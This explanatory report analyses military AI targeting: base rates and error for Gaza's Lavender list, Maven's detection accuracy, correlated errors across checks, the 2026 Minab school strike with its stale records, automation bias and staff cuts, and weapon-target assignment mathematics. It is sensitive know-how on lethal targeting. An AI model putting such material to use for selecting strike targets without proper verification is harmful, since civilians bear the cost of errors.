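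In a hypothetical population of 500,000 people, 30,000 are militants, a base rate of 6 per cent. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups flags 27,000 militants and wrongly flags 47,000 other people, 10 per cent of the non-militants. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are militants, is 27,000 out of 74,000, or 36 per cent, so most of the people flagged are not militants even though the test is 90 per cent accurate.

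The army can then apply a second test to everyone on the list. This helps less if the second test makes the same mistakes as the first.

| People still flagged | Militants | Others | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |
| After a second, independent test of the same quality | 24,300 | 4,700 | 84% |
| After a second test that repeats half of the false flags | 24,300 | 25,850 | 48% |
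| After a second test that draws on the same flawed data | 27,000 | 47,000 | 36% |

The last row describes a test that gives the same results as the first because it uses the same information. It adds no new evidence, but an officer who sees that two systems agree may feel much more confident. Even if the second test repeats only a tenth of the first test's false flags and assesses the rest independently, nearly 9,000 innocent people stay on the list instead of 4,700.

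A high base rate has the opposite effect. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays an argument for accepting more algorithmic error at sea than in a city. Commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so nearly every ship still there would belong to the enemy. If 80 of 100 vessels in the zone are hostile, the 90 per cent test flags 72 of them and 2 others, a positive predictive value of 97 per cent. The same software's flags are far more reliable here because there are so few harmless ships to misidentify. But the argument depends on the civilian ships having left, and fishing crews may not have heard the warning.

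### Two meanings of "90 per cent accurate"

"90 per cent accurate" can mean that a tool puts 90 per cent of everyone it examines in the right group, which is its overall accuracy. It can also mean that 90 per cent of the people it flags belong on the list, which is its positive predictive value. On a list of 37,000 people, the number that Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, the two meanings can imply very different numbers of people wrongly listed.

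If the figure is a positive predictive value, the list contains 33,300 militants and 3,700 others. If it is overall accuracy, the answer depends on the population. In the invented population of 500,000, a tool with 90 per cent accuracy makes 50,000 mistakes. If it lists 37,000 people, the list must contain 8,500 militants and 28,500 others, so only 23 per cent of the people on it are militants. The tool also misses 21,500 militants. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since a tool that flagged nobody would score 94 per cent.

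Accounts of Lavender suggest that intelligence staff measured its positive predictive value, because they reportedly drew their sample from people the system had already selected. The Lieber Institute concludes that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians, which fits the figure of 3,700.

This is the more favourable reading for Lavender, and it implies that the tool was remarkably good. If 3,700 of 470,000 non-militants ended up on the list, the software wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of them, even though it relied on clues such as chat groups and changed phones. A strict cut-off could achieve that, but such a low error rate is a reason to ask how the staff decided who was a militant.

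The staff who checked the sample needed *ground truth*, which is knowledge of the right answer from a source other than the tool. Developers of a vehicle detector can get it by parking a known vehicle in a field. The army had no comparable way to establish who in Gaza belonged to Hamas. Human Rights Watch observes that applying Lavender's apparent learning method to a large population leaves many data points unconfirmed. The staff were probably comparing the software's judgment with that of other analysts.

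With a random sample of 300 people, chance would normally move the result by only three or four percentage points, but the reviewers' mistakes could move it much further. If they confirmed every militant but also wrongly confirmed half of the civilians, a list that was 80 per cent right would appear to be 90 per cent right. It would include 7,400 wrongly listed people, not the 3,700 suggested by the review.

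Further checks by analysts could have removed most of the civilians from Lavender's list. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the recommendations might have been a useful start if the army had employed enough analysts to examine each of the 37,000 people further. If the list was 90 per cent right, it included about 3,700 civilians, and about 370 would have remained if the analysts had used new evidence to clear nine in ten of them. Working eight-hour days, 100 analysts would have needed about 46 days to spend an hour on each person, compared with just over two hours to spend 20 seconds on each.

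### How well Maven recognises objects

Early reports on the accuracy of Maven's vision models differ, perhaps because they describe different deployments. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first combat trials, in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), discussing Somalia in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the software's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

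Both figures could also be true of the same model. If a drone films 100 vehicles and the software finds 80 of them, its success rate is 80 per cent. If it also labels 100 rocks and clouds as vehicles, 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 per cent, are wrong. A commander can use the success rate to judge how many real vehicles the software will find, but the number of false detections an analyst has to discard depends on the share that are wrong.

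In the best-known comparison of Maven with people, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent or less in bad conditions such as snow. The Kyiv Independent, which relayed the comparison, noted that it involved various types of imagery and that the technology was improving. The figures may not reflect how Maven's current models perform.

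These figures can still show how much detection depends on the way the software and the analysts are linked. Suppose their errors are independent. If analysts look only at what the software flags, a tank is found only when both detect it, so they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 per cent of the tanks, which is worse than analysts working alone. If analysts search all the imagery and use the software as a second check, a tank is missed only when both miss it, so they find about 94 per cent. The second arrangement produces more false alarms and requires analysts to look at everything, which Project Maven was supposed to spare them.

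*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports some later figures from it. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models did poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for use there. A single success rate for "Maven" therefore means little unless the model, place and weather are also given.

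The review also reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over a district of 400 square kilometres, that would be 4,000 false detections. If the district contained 50 tanks and the software found 30, fewer than 1 in 100 of its detections would be tanks. Even an analyst who kept all 30 tanks and rejected 99 per cent of the false detections would pass on 40 false ones. This is the same problem as with the list of militants, because a square kilometre of farmland contains many objects and hardly any tanks.

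Officials have since been more specific about speed than about accuracy. In Defense One (2025), Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, partly because of work to improve the models' accuracy and efficiency. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* refers to "high accuracy". The agency has formal criteria for evaluating models and a standard "model card" for documenting them, and according to MeriTalk it has accredited two models, one from its Maven programme. Publishing even part of the test results on those cards would be more informative than a general assurance.

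### Mistakes that survive the checks

Several filters in a chain can all pass the same mistake, often because they share data. In Gaza, both Lavender and Where's Daddy relied on phone data. Human Rights Watch describes another tool that tracked phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 sections of Gaza. After Israel cut the electricity, people had trouble charging their phones, so a family whose phones had died could be counted as having left. When a man's file, his location and the apparent emptiness of his street all seem to support a strike, all three may rest on the same faulty phone data.

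Old records cause similar trouble. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis indicating that the school in Minab stood inside an Iranian naval compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. A file that predates the wall would cause errors at every stage that relied on it.

Airwars describes a fictional strike in which an analyst has to review the evidence behind a man's risk score, including his social media posts. But she reads the posts in machine translation, and software has already used such translations to build his profile. If the translation makes a football slogan sound like support for the enemy, it raises the score and also seems to confirm it when the analyst checks it.

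Extra sources do not make targeting more accurate when they repeat one another. Ten reports of a launcher, for example, are weak evidence if nine were copied from the first. This matters for data fusion because its supporters expect more sources to improve accuracy. RUSI's analyst accepts that sifting far more intelligence than people can handle would reduce unintended casualties, if more intelligence does improve accuracy and the system is reliable.

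Manson mentions asking a language model to check its own answer as one of the safeguards available to the military. This may catch slips, but a model that misread an intercepted message could well misread it again, and several agents running on the same model could share the error. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her they could rein in errors "rather well", and said this claim needs continual testing.

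A human analyst is a more independent check than a second run of the same model, but the same things can fool her. Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, an error any analyst would catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, observes that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. As models improve, the absurd errors disappear first, leaving mistakes such as confusing a grain trailer with a launcher it closely resembles. The analyst may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if she is as careful as before.

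Damage reports can carry a mistake into the next version of the software. Suppose a bomb destroys that trailer. The drone's video shows burnt metal, and an assessor who trusts the file writes "launcher destroyed". If developers then add the earlier pictures of the trailer to their training data as confirmed images of a launcher, the next model will be more likely to make the same mistake. The same can happen with people. If an army adds 1,000 men it has killed to its records of known militants, and the list it used was 84 per cent right, 160 of those new examples will be men who were not militants. Missed targets produce no damage reports, so they add little to the training data.

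Retraining during a war can help. Early in the war in Ukraine, Americans had their models retrained overnight on images of the Russian tank columns heading for Kyiv, and the models began to detect more of them. The labels on those images were probably sound, since a column of tanks on a main road is hard to mistake for anything else. It isn't publicly known how much armed forces also train models on their own strike reports. An army that does so should exclude from the training data any label based only on the original targeting file.

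Information about uncertainty is also lost between stages. In Airwars' story, a man called Christo gets a risk score of seven out of ten, and the software classifies everyone with seven or more as a member of the enemy's army. After that, his file looks the same as that of a man with a ten. A drone then films people loading what the software labels as large boxes or crates, and the analyst concludes that they probably contain material for attacks. The commander reads a recommendation to strike that treats both Christo's membership and the contents of the boxes as settled. If there is a 60 per cent chance that he is a member and a 70 per cent chance that the boxes hold weapons, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 42 per cent.

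Software could pass each stage's confidence scores along with its labels, so that the commander sees how much uncertainty has accumulated. This would help only if someone had checked the scores against real outcomes. The software would also have to show which judgments came from the same source, or the commander might count one piece of evidence twice.

### Human chains err too

Defenders of Maven reply that people make these mistakes too. Kraus recounts an American drone strike that did not involve Maven and killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. One member of the Maven team said the ten would have lived if AI had been put on drone video sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that the machine can't be worse than a human.

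There is good evidence for part of this. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. During a live raid, an algorithm also spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

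These cases show that software can be a valuable extra filter when people have overlooked somebody. They are much weaker evidence about strikes where people saw the victim but misjudged who he was, and they don't show how often the same software raises false alarms. In the 2024 figures, the corps' own soldiers were better than Maven at recognising tanks, so the claim that "the machine can't be worse" is also too strong. Still, the history of human error shows that nobody should compare an automated chain with a perfect one.

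A fair comparison would put the same cases through a human chain and a linked one, and compare the strikes each would have ordered. The army could do this in an exercise, where the organisers know which vehicles are targets because they placed them. They would need to include decoys and a realistic number of harmless vehicles, since any system would look more accurate than it is on a range containing only tanks. Both teams would need to work at the pace of a real campaign. The organisers would also have to count missed targets as well as false ones, since otherwise a team could get the best score by approving no strikes.

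Such a test needn't be huge. If one chain wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmless vehicles and the other 5 per cent, testing each on about 430 harmless vehicles would usually reveal the difference. The test should also include a third team that uses the software but has a second analyst check every target against separate evidence. Without that team, the test would compare only a fast chain with a slow one and leave out the option of keeping the software and adding a second check.

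Exercises can't reproduce everything about a war, especially the difficulty of telling a fighter from his neighbour. To check how well the system does this, a military could have a separate team investigate a random sample of real cases, including people and vehicles the system rejected, using sources the original chain did not have. Manson would also like the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The number of sources would be more informative if the military also said how many were independent.

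## Target vetting and the strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two missiles, almost certainly American, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and American targeting records still listed it as military years after it became a school, the kind of mistake that vetting is supposed to find.

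### What the two checks cover

Validation, which checks a target against the commander's aims and the law, is mandatory because a commander must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate, is optional. A former senior intelligence official, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. US Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it isn't publicly known whether it started formal vetting.

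The Minab site would have passed validation easily. The Guards' navy was high on Central Command's list, and its bases are lawful targets. An officer whose file described the building as part of such a base could have applied every rule correctly and still approved a strike on a school.

Commanders order vetting when a target seems easy to misidentify or may have a civilian use, and staff would normally learn about those risks from the target's file. If the file wrongly describes a school as a naval building, it gives staff no reason to ask for the vetting that would find the error.

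In a letter published by his office, Sen. Kaine complained to the defense secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after an analyst raised doubts in 2019. If he is right, the repeated reviews gave little protection because each reviewer started from the same description of the building.

### How a record goes out of date

The authoritative target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the database and is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). The replacement is years behind schedule. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

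Specialists usually designate a building as a target under several layers of oversight, years before any attack. After that, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike, according to a former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The New York Times (2026) reports that intelligence officers should then use National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency data to update and verify older Defense Intelligence Agency records.

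This saves analysts from constantly rechecking thousands of buildings that nobody plans to attack. But it puts off much of the checking until just before a war, when analysts may have to review hundreds of old records at once. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos guesses at how the error could have lasted so long, even if people reviewed the site several times. He assumes that the database gave the whole naval compound a single identification number. If so, an analyst could have looked at the site, seen an active base and confirmed the entry without noticing that one building no longer belonged to it.

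### From naval compound to target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the compound, and the school had its own entrance. Other images show that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the authoritative database, so the target's classification stayed the same.

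Planners may also have used outdated imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because an image taken seven years before the strike would be from about 2019, and commercial images already showed the painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The image may have been older or less detailed than reported, or it may have shown the changes but the people looking at it didn't realise what they meant. In that last case, a newer image alone might not have helped.

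*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of those recommended for the first day. Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from DIA data.

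According to people briefed on the inquiry, that data labelled the school building itself as a military target. So the missiles probably hit the target planners had chosen, and more accurate weapons would not have saved the school.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. The first missile hit shortly after 11:15, while many pupils were still waiting, and the second followed within about a minute.

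### How many people died

Early counts were confused because many of the bodies were unrecognisable. Iranian state media settled on 168 dead, and Iranian officials later said at least 175. Some reports list 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from mistaking the total death toll for the number of children.

In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026) has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168. The evidence best supports a toll close to 157, partly because the prosecutor lowered the number despite having a political reason to keep it higher. Iran's football team still wore "#168" pins at the World Cup, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

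### What is established and what unnamed officials have said

Publicly available satellite images show that the school stood apart from the base. Videos and photographs suggest that a precision strike hit the school at about the time that missiles hit the base next door. The New York Times verified footage of a Tomahawk hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses that missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

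Nearly everything known about why it happened comes from people who would not give their names.

| Report (2026) | What it added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | A preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated data | People briefed on the inquiry |
| Bloomberg, June | The analyst's 2019 note, in a tool not linked to the main database | Unnamed officials |
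| CNN, July | Commanders went ahead despite warnings that records were out of date | Three unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg, September | Staff relied too much on Maven, and nobody on the civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Officials involved in the inquiry |

Some of these claims have more support than others. The Washington Post also confirmed the preliminary finding with its own sources, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and so did NPR, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that this information had not reached the people developing targets.

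There is less evidence that commanders ignored warnings. Straight Arrow News, summarising CNN, reports that both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that some Iranian target records needed review. Two of CNN's three sources said senior commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

CNN's account is also hard to reconcile with part of Bloomberg's. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the September investigation, confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. Both could be true if the warning appeared on so many old records that officers had come to treat it as routine. The Pentagon's report might settle the matter by stating who saw the warning on this record.

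### The unpublished investigation

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike. A general from outside Central Command submitted a version of the report in April. Central Command kept it, and an official told CNN the delay was due to a need to examine failures going back years. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay the report's release until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On November 22, after the elections, the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, still described the cause as officially undisclosed.

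A defence policy bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The deadline would have little force as long as officials could say the investigation wasn't complete. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

The delay may also have kept useful information from officers who were still choosing targets. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that analysts finished the first two phases of damage assessment within a week, establishing that the strike had hit the school and that the United States was responsible. But as of early July nobody had ordered the third phase, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central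 Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators.

One US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have, and that senior leaders feared another embarrassing assessment from the DIA, whose director had lost his job after the agency contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

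### Old data, haste, trust in software and staff cuts

Officials and outside experts give four main explanations, which are compatible but differ in how much blame falls on people, software and political leaders.

The strongest case is for blaming poorly kept records, because the school would not have been on the target list if it had been classified correctly. The same kind of mistake happened without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

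In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blame the strike on the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

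According to Newser, people familiar with the operation gave the Washington Post a different account of the record. They said the building was listed as a factory and that somebody may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. If they are right, the military had the wrong location as well as old information, and checking the record's date would not have been enough.

Haste helps explain why nobody corrected the record in time. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a recent image with a target's file, checking a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Full vetting takes much longer, but a quick look might be enough to spot a playground. The intelligence agencies have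 dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands, so a lack of time doesn't fully explain the failure unless commanders had assigned them all more urgent work.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why. Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff who believed it was also checking the intelligence in that time would have had less reason to check it themselves, an example of automation bias.

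Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but not to the charge that people relied on it for something it wasn't built to do. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the data, but that users often understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Whoever trained Central Command's staff should have told them plainly what Maven did not check.

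The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have reviewed the site separately. Civilian-harm teams map the places civilians use, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. About 200 people did this work across the military before Hegseth cut roughly 90 per cent of them. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required the Pentagon to create, went from more than 30 people to seven, according to an October letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

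No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning, so even a full team might have had no say. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have found the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. The lists were already out of date before the cuts.

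### What Maven did

There is no public evidence that software independently chose the school. The military had classified the building as a target before anyone entered it into Maven. The claim that the school "emerged" as a recommended target could mean that an algorithm ranked it highly, or that staff used Maven to sort a list and made the recommendation themselves.

The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, made by the AI company Anthropic, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a narrower role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of this building.

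In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, officials told Bloomberg about over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as designed while people trusted it too much.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That fits what Central Command says about its procedures. But human approval would not have helped much if the approver saw only the wrong classification.

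### The dispute over feasible precautions

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States clearly did not do so and that the strike was a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school. A violation becomes a war crime only if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

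The American government has replied only that it "does not target civilians", which doesn't address whether it checked the target carefully enough. In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). Missiles nearby could be a lawful target without making the school one. Amnesty International, which also considers the strike unlawful, says Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

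Much of the argument about recklessness depends on CNN's unconfirmed report. A commander who saw a warning about this record and ignored it to save time would be in a much worse legal position than one who never saw it.

### More checking by AI

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

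Whether these checks are independent depends on what information they use. If the new software had reviewed the Minab file in February and only compared the DIA's classification with an old image that analysts had filed under the same label, it would probably have found no inconsistency. If it had compared dates, it could have warned that the record was old, but commanders had reportedly already bypassed warnings like that. A recent image or a public map showing a school would have been evidence from outside the file. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

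Software that checks target files could let more errors through if analysts stop checking the files themselves. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 20 are wrong and analysts catch half of the errors, leaving 10. If new software catches 80 per cent and the analysts stop checking, 4 errors remain. If the software catches only 40 per cent, 12 remain, more than when the analysts worked alone. If the analysts keep checking and their mistakes are independent of the software's, even the weaker program reduces the number to 6. Central Command has not published the figures needed to tell which of these cases is closest to its own.

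Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school, someone still has to get the DIA to change the record. Otherwise the warning will stay in one system and the wrong classification in another, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

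## Matching weapons to targets

The missiles that hit the school in Minab probably landed where planners had aimed them. Choosing a weapon for a target, known as weapon-target pairing, is separate from checking the target, so a force can do it well and still destroy the wrong building. Armies had pairing software long before they had software that could recognise a vehicle in a video.

### The assignment problem

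When a force has several weapons and several targets, the choices affect one another, because a missile sent at one target is no longer available for the next. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, gave an early mathematical treatment of this. In the standard version, staff give each target a value and estimate each weapon's chance of destroying it. The best plan is the one that leaves the least expected value surviving:

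minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

Vᵢ is the value of target i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j destroys target i. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j is assigned to target i and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can be assigned to only one target. The product Π is the chance that every weapon sent at a target fails. Multiplying that chance by the target's value gives its expected surviving value, and Σ adds this up over all targets.

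Suppose there are two targets, a launcher worth 10 and a radar worth 6, and two weapons with these chances of success:

| | Launcher (worth 10) | Radar (worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weapon B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The best single match is A against the launcher, which destroys an expected value of 8. Using B against the radar then adds 1.2, for a total of 9.2. Sending B against the launcher and A against the radar instead destroys 6 + 4.2, or 10.2. Out of a total value of 16, the first plan leaves 6.8 intact and the second leaves 5.8. The second plan is better because only A is effective against the radar, while B is fairly effective against the launcher. If all the weapons were identical, choosing the best remaining match each time would always give the best plan.

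Manne compared the problem to assigning staff to jobs. A manager who gives each worker one job can score every match separately and add up the scores, but a weapon's contribution depends on what else is attacking the same target. B adds 6 if nothing else is attacking the launcher, but only 1.2 if A is already attacking it, because B then matters only when A fails. Manne showed that a simpler calculation, which adds up the contributions, ordinarily comes close to the right answer.

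With two weapons and two targets, there are only four plans that use both weapons. With twenty of each, there are about 10²⁶ plans that use every weapon, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than three billion years to try them all. Good methods skip most plans, but in 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, and that such a method would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have none. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related problem, describes their result as "at least weakly" NP-complete. It also shows that if the number of targets is fixed, a program can get as close to the best plan as its user likes in a reasonable time.

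The 1986 result applies to the worst cases, and a commander seldom needs a perfect plan. Researchers have developed many methods that quickly find good ones. In the title of a 2025 paper, Bertsimas and Paskov promise solutions to large-scale problems "in seconds" (cited in Chen and Xu, 2026, *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*). So the calculation is probably no longer the hard part for most forces.

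### What the formula takes as given

*On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959), an early follow-up to Manne's paper, gave a method for cases where target values are "assumed known". In a war, someone has to set those values, such as 10 for the launcher and 6 for the radar. If staff raise the launcher's value to 14, the best plan becomes sending both weapons at it and none at the radar, even though nothing on the battlefield has changed.

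The chances of success are also estimates. Suppose weapon A finds its target by infrared, and its 0.7 chance against the radar comes from tests in clear weather. If today's cloud cuts that chance to 0.2, a program still using 0.7 will pick a plan with a calculated destroyed target value of 10.2. That plan will actually destroy 7.2 on average, while the plan it rejected would have destroyed 9.2. The formula also assumes that weapons fail independently, but two missiles with the same wrong coordinates will both miss.

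The formula does not test whether a target is lawful. If the "radar" is really a school and the record is out of date, the program still counts its expected destruction as a gain of 4.2. Staff who are only 60 per cent sure that the building is a radar could reduce its value from 6 to 3.6, and the best plan would then be to send both weapons at the launcher. Reducing the value is better than ignoring the doubt, but it treats a strike on a school as no worse than a wasted missile unless staff also enter a limit on civilian harm.

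The basic formula gives an unused weapon no value, so firing everything always scores best. A commander who is short of missiles needs to know how much each one adds. With A alone, the best plan destroys 8, so adding B contributes another 2.2. If B is likely to be worth more than that next week, the commander should keep it. Staff can account for a weapon's future value by subtracting it from the score of any plan that uses the weapon, but someone has to set that value.

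Most of the judgment in pairing weapons with targets therefore goes into setting the numerical inputs, and an optimal plan is only as good as those inputs and the target list.

### From AFATDS to Maven

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) has helped US Army artillery units match weapons to targets since the 1990s. Before an operation, staff enter the commander's priorities, such as hitting rocket launchers before supply trucks. They also enter rules, such as which munitions to prefer against each kind of target and where a unit needs someone else's agreement before firing. When a request for fire arrives, the software checks it against these entries and suggests a unit and a munition. Staff therefore enter the commander's main judgments before anyone knows which particular targets will appear. According to Sandboxx, Maven can send fire missions to AFATDS.

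The Army is now trying out a successor, the Artillery Execution Suite. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes its use by the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado, in December 2025. In the same series of exercises, the division trained AI models to find and nominate targets in sensor data, and the commander reviewed the results before deciding whether to order a fire mission. An Army colonel responsible for data and AI warned that while headquarters have almost unlimited storage and computing power, "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." This matters for pairing because a program that can't get a battery's current ammunition count may recommend a unit with nothing suitable to fire.

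The best-known claim about faster pairing concerns Firestorm, a program the Army used at Project Convergence 2020, a demonstration in the Arizona desert. The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* describes Firestorm as a system that delivers reconnaissance data, recommends the best "shooters" and assigns their tasks. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), officials said that the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to engage had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The time depended on the quality of the network and how many times the data had to be relayed.

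Other accounts differ. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who ran the Army command responsible, says it took less than 20 seconds from detection until the artillery opened fire, rather than until the order was given. Another U.S. Army account gives Firestorm's time as 32 seconds. None of these figures includes the shell's flight or the search before detection. The defence publisher Janes reported that the 20-second goal was "seemingly achieved", but that there were several misfires, after which people began asking whether the network was a single point of failure.

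The September demonstrations used two sensors, two shooters and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020). An officer could compare the possible pairings by hand. The time saved must have come mainly from moving data between systems, and the demonstrations provide little evidence of how well Firestorm would choose among fifty guns.

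The government owns Firestorm, so programmers could change it during the exercise without asking a company. A general told The Washington Times (2020) that this was a huge benefit. Soldiers can get a fault fixed the same day, but the program they use in the afternoon may then differ slightly from the one the Army tested that morning.

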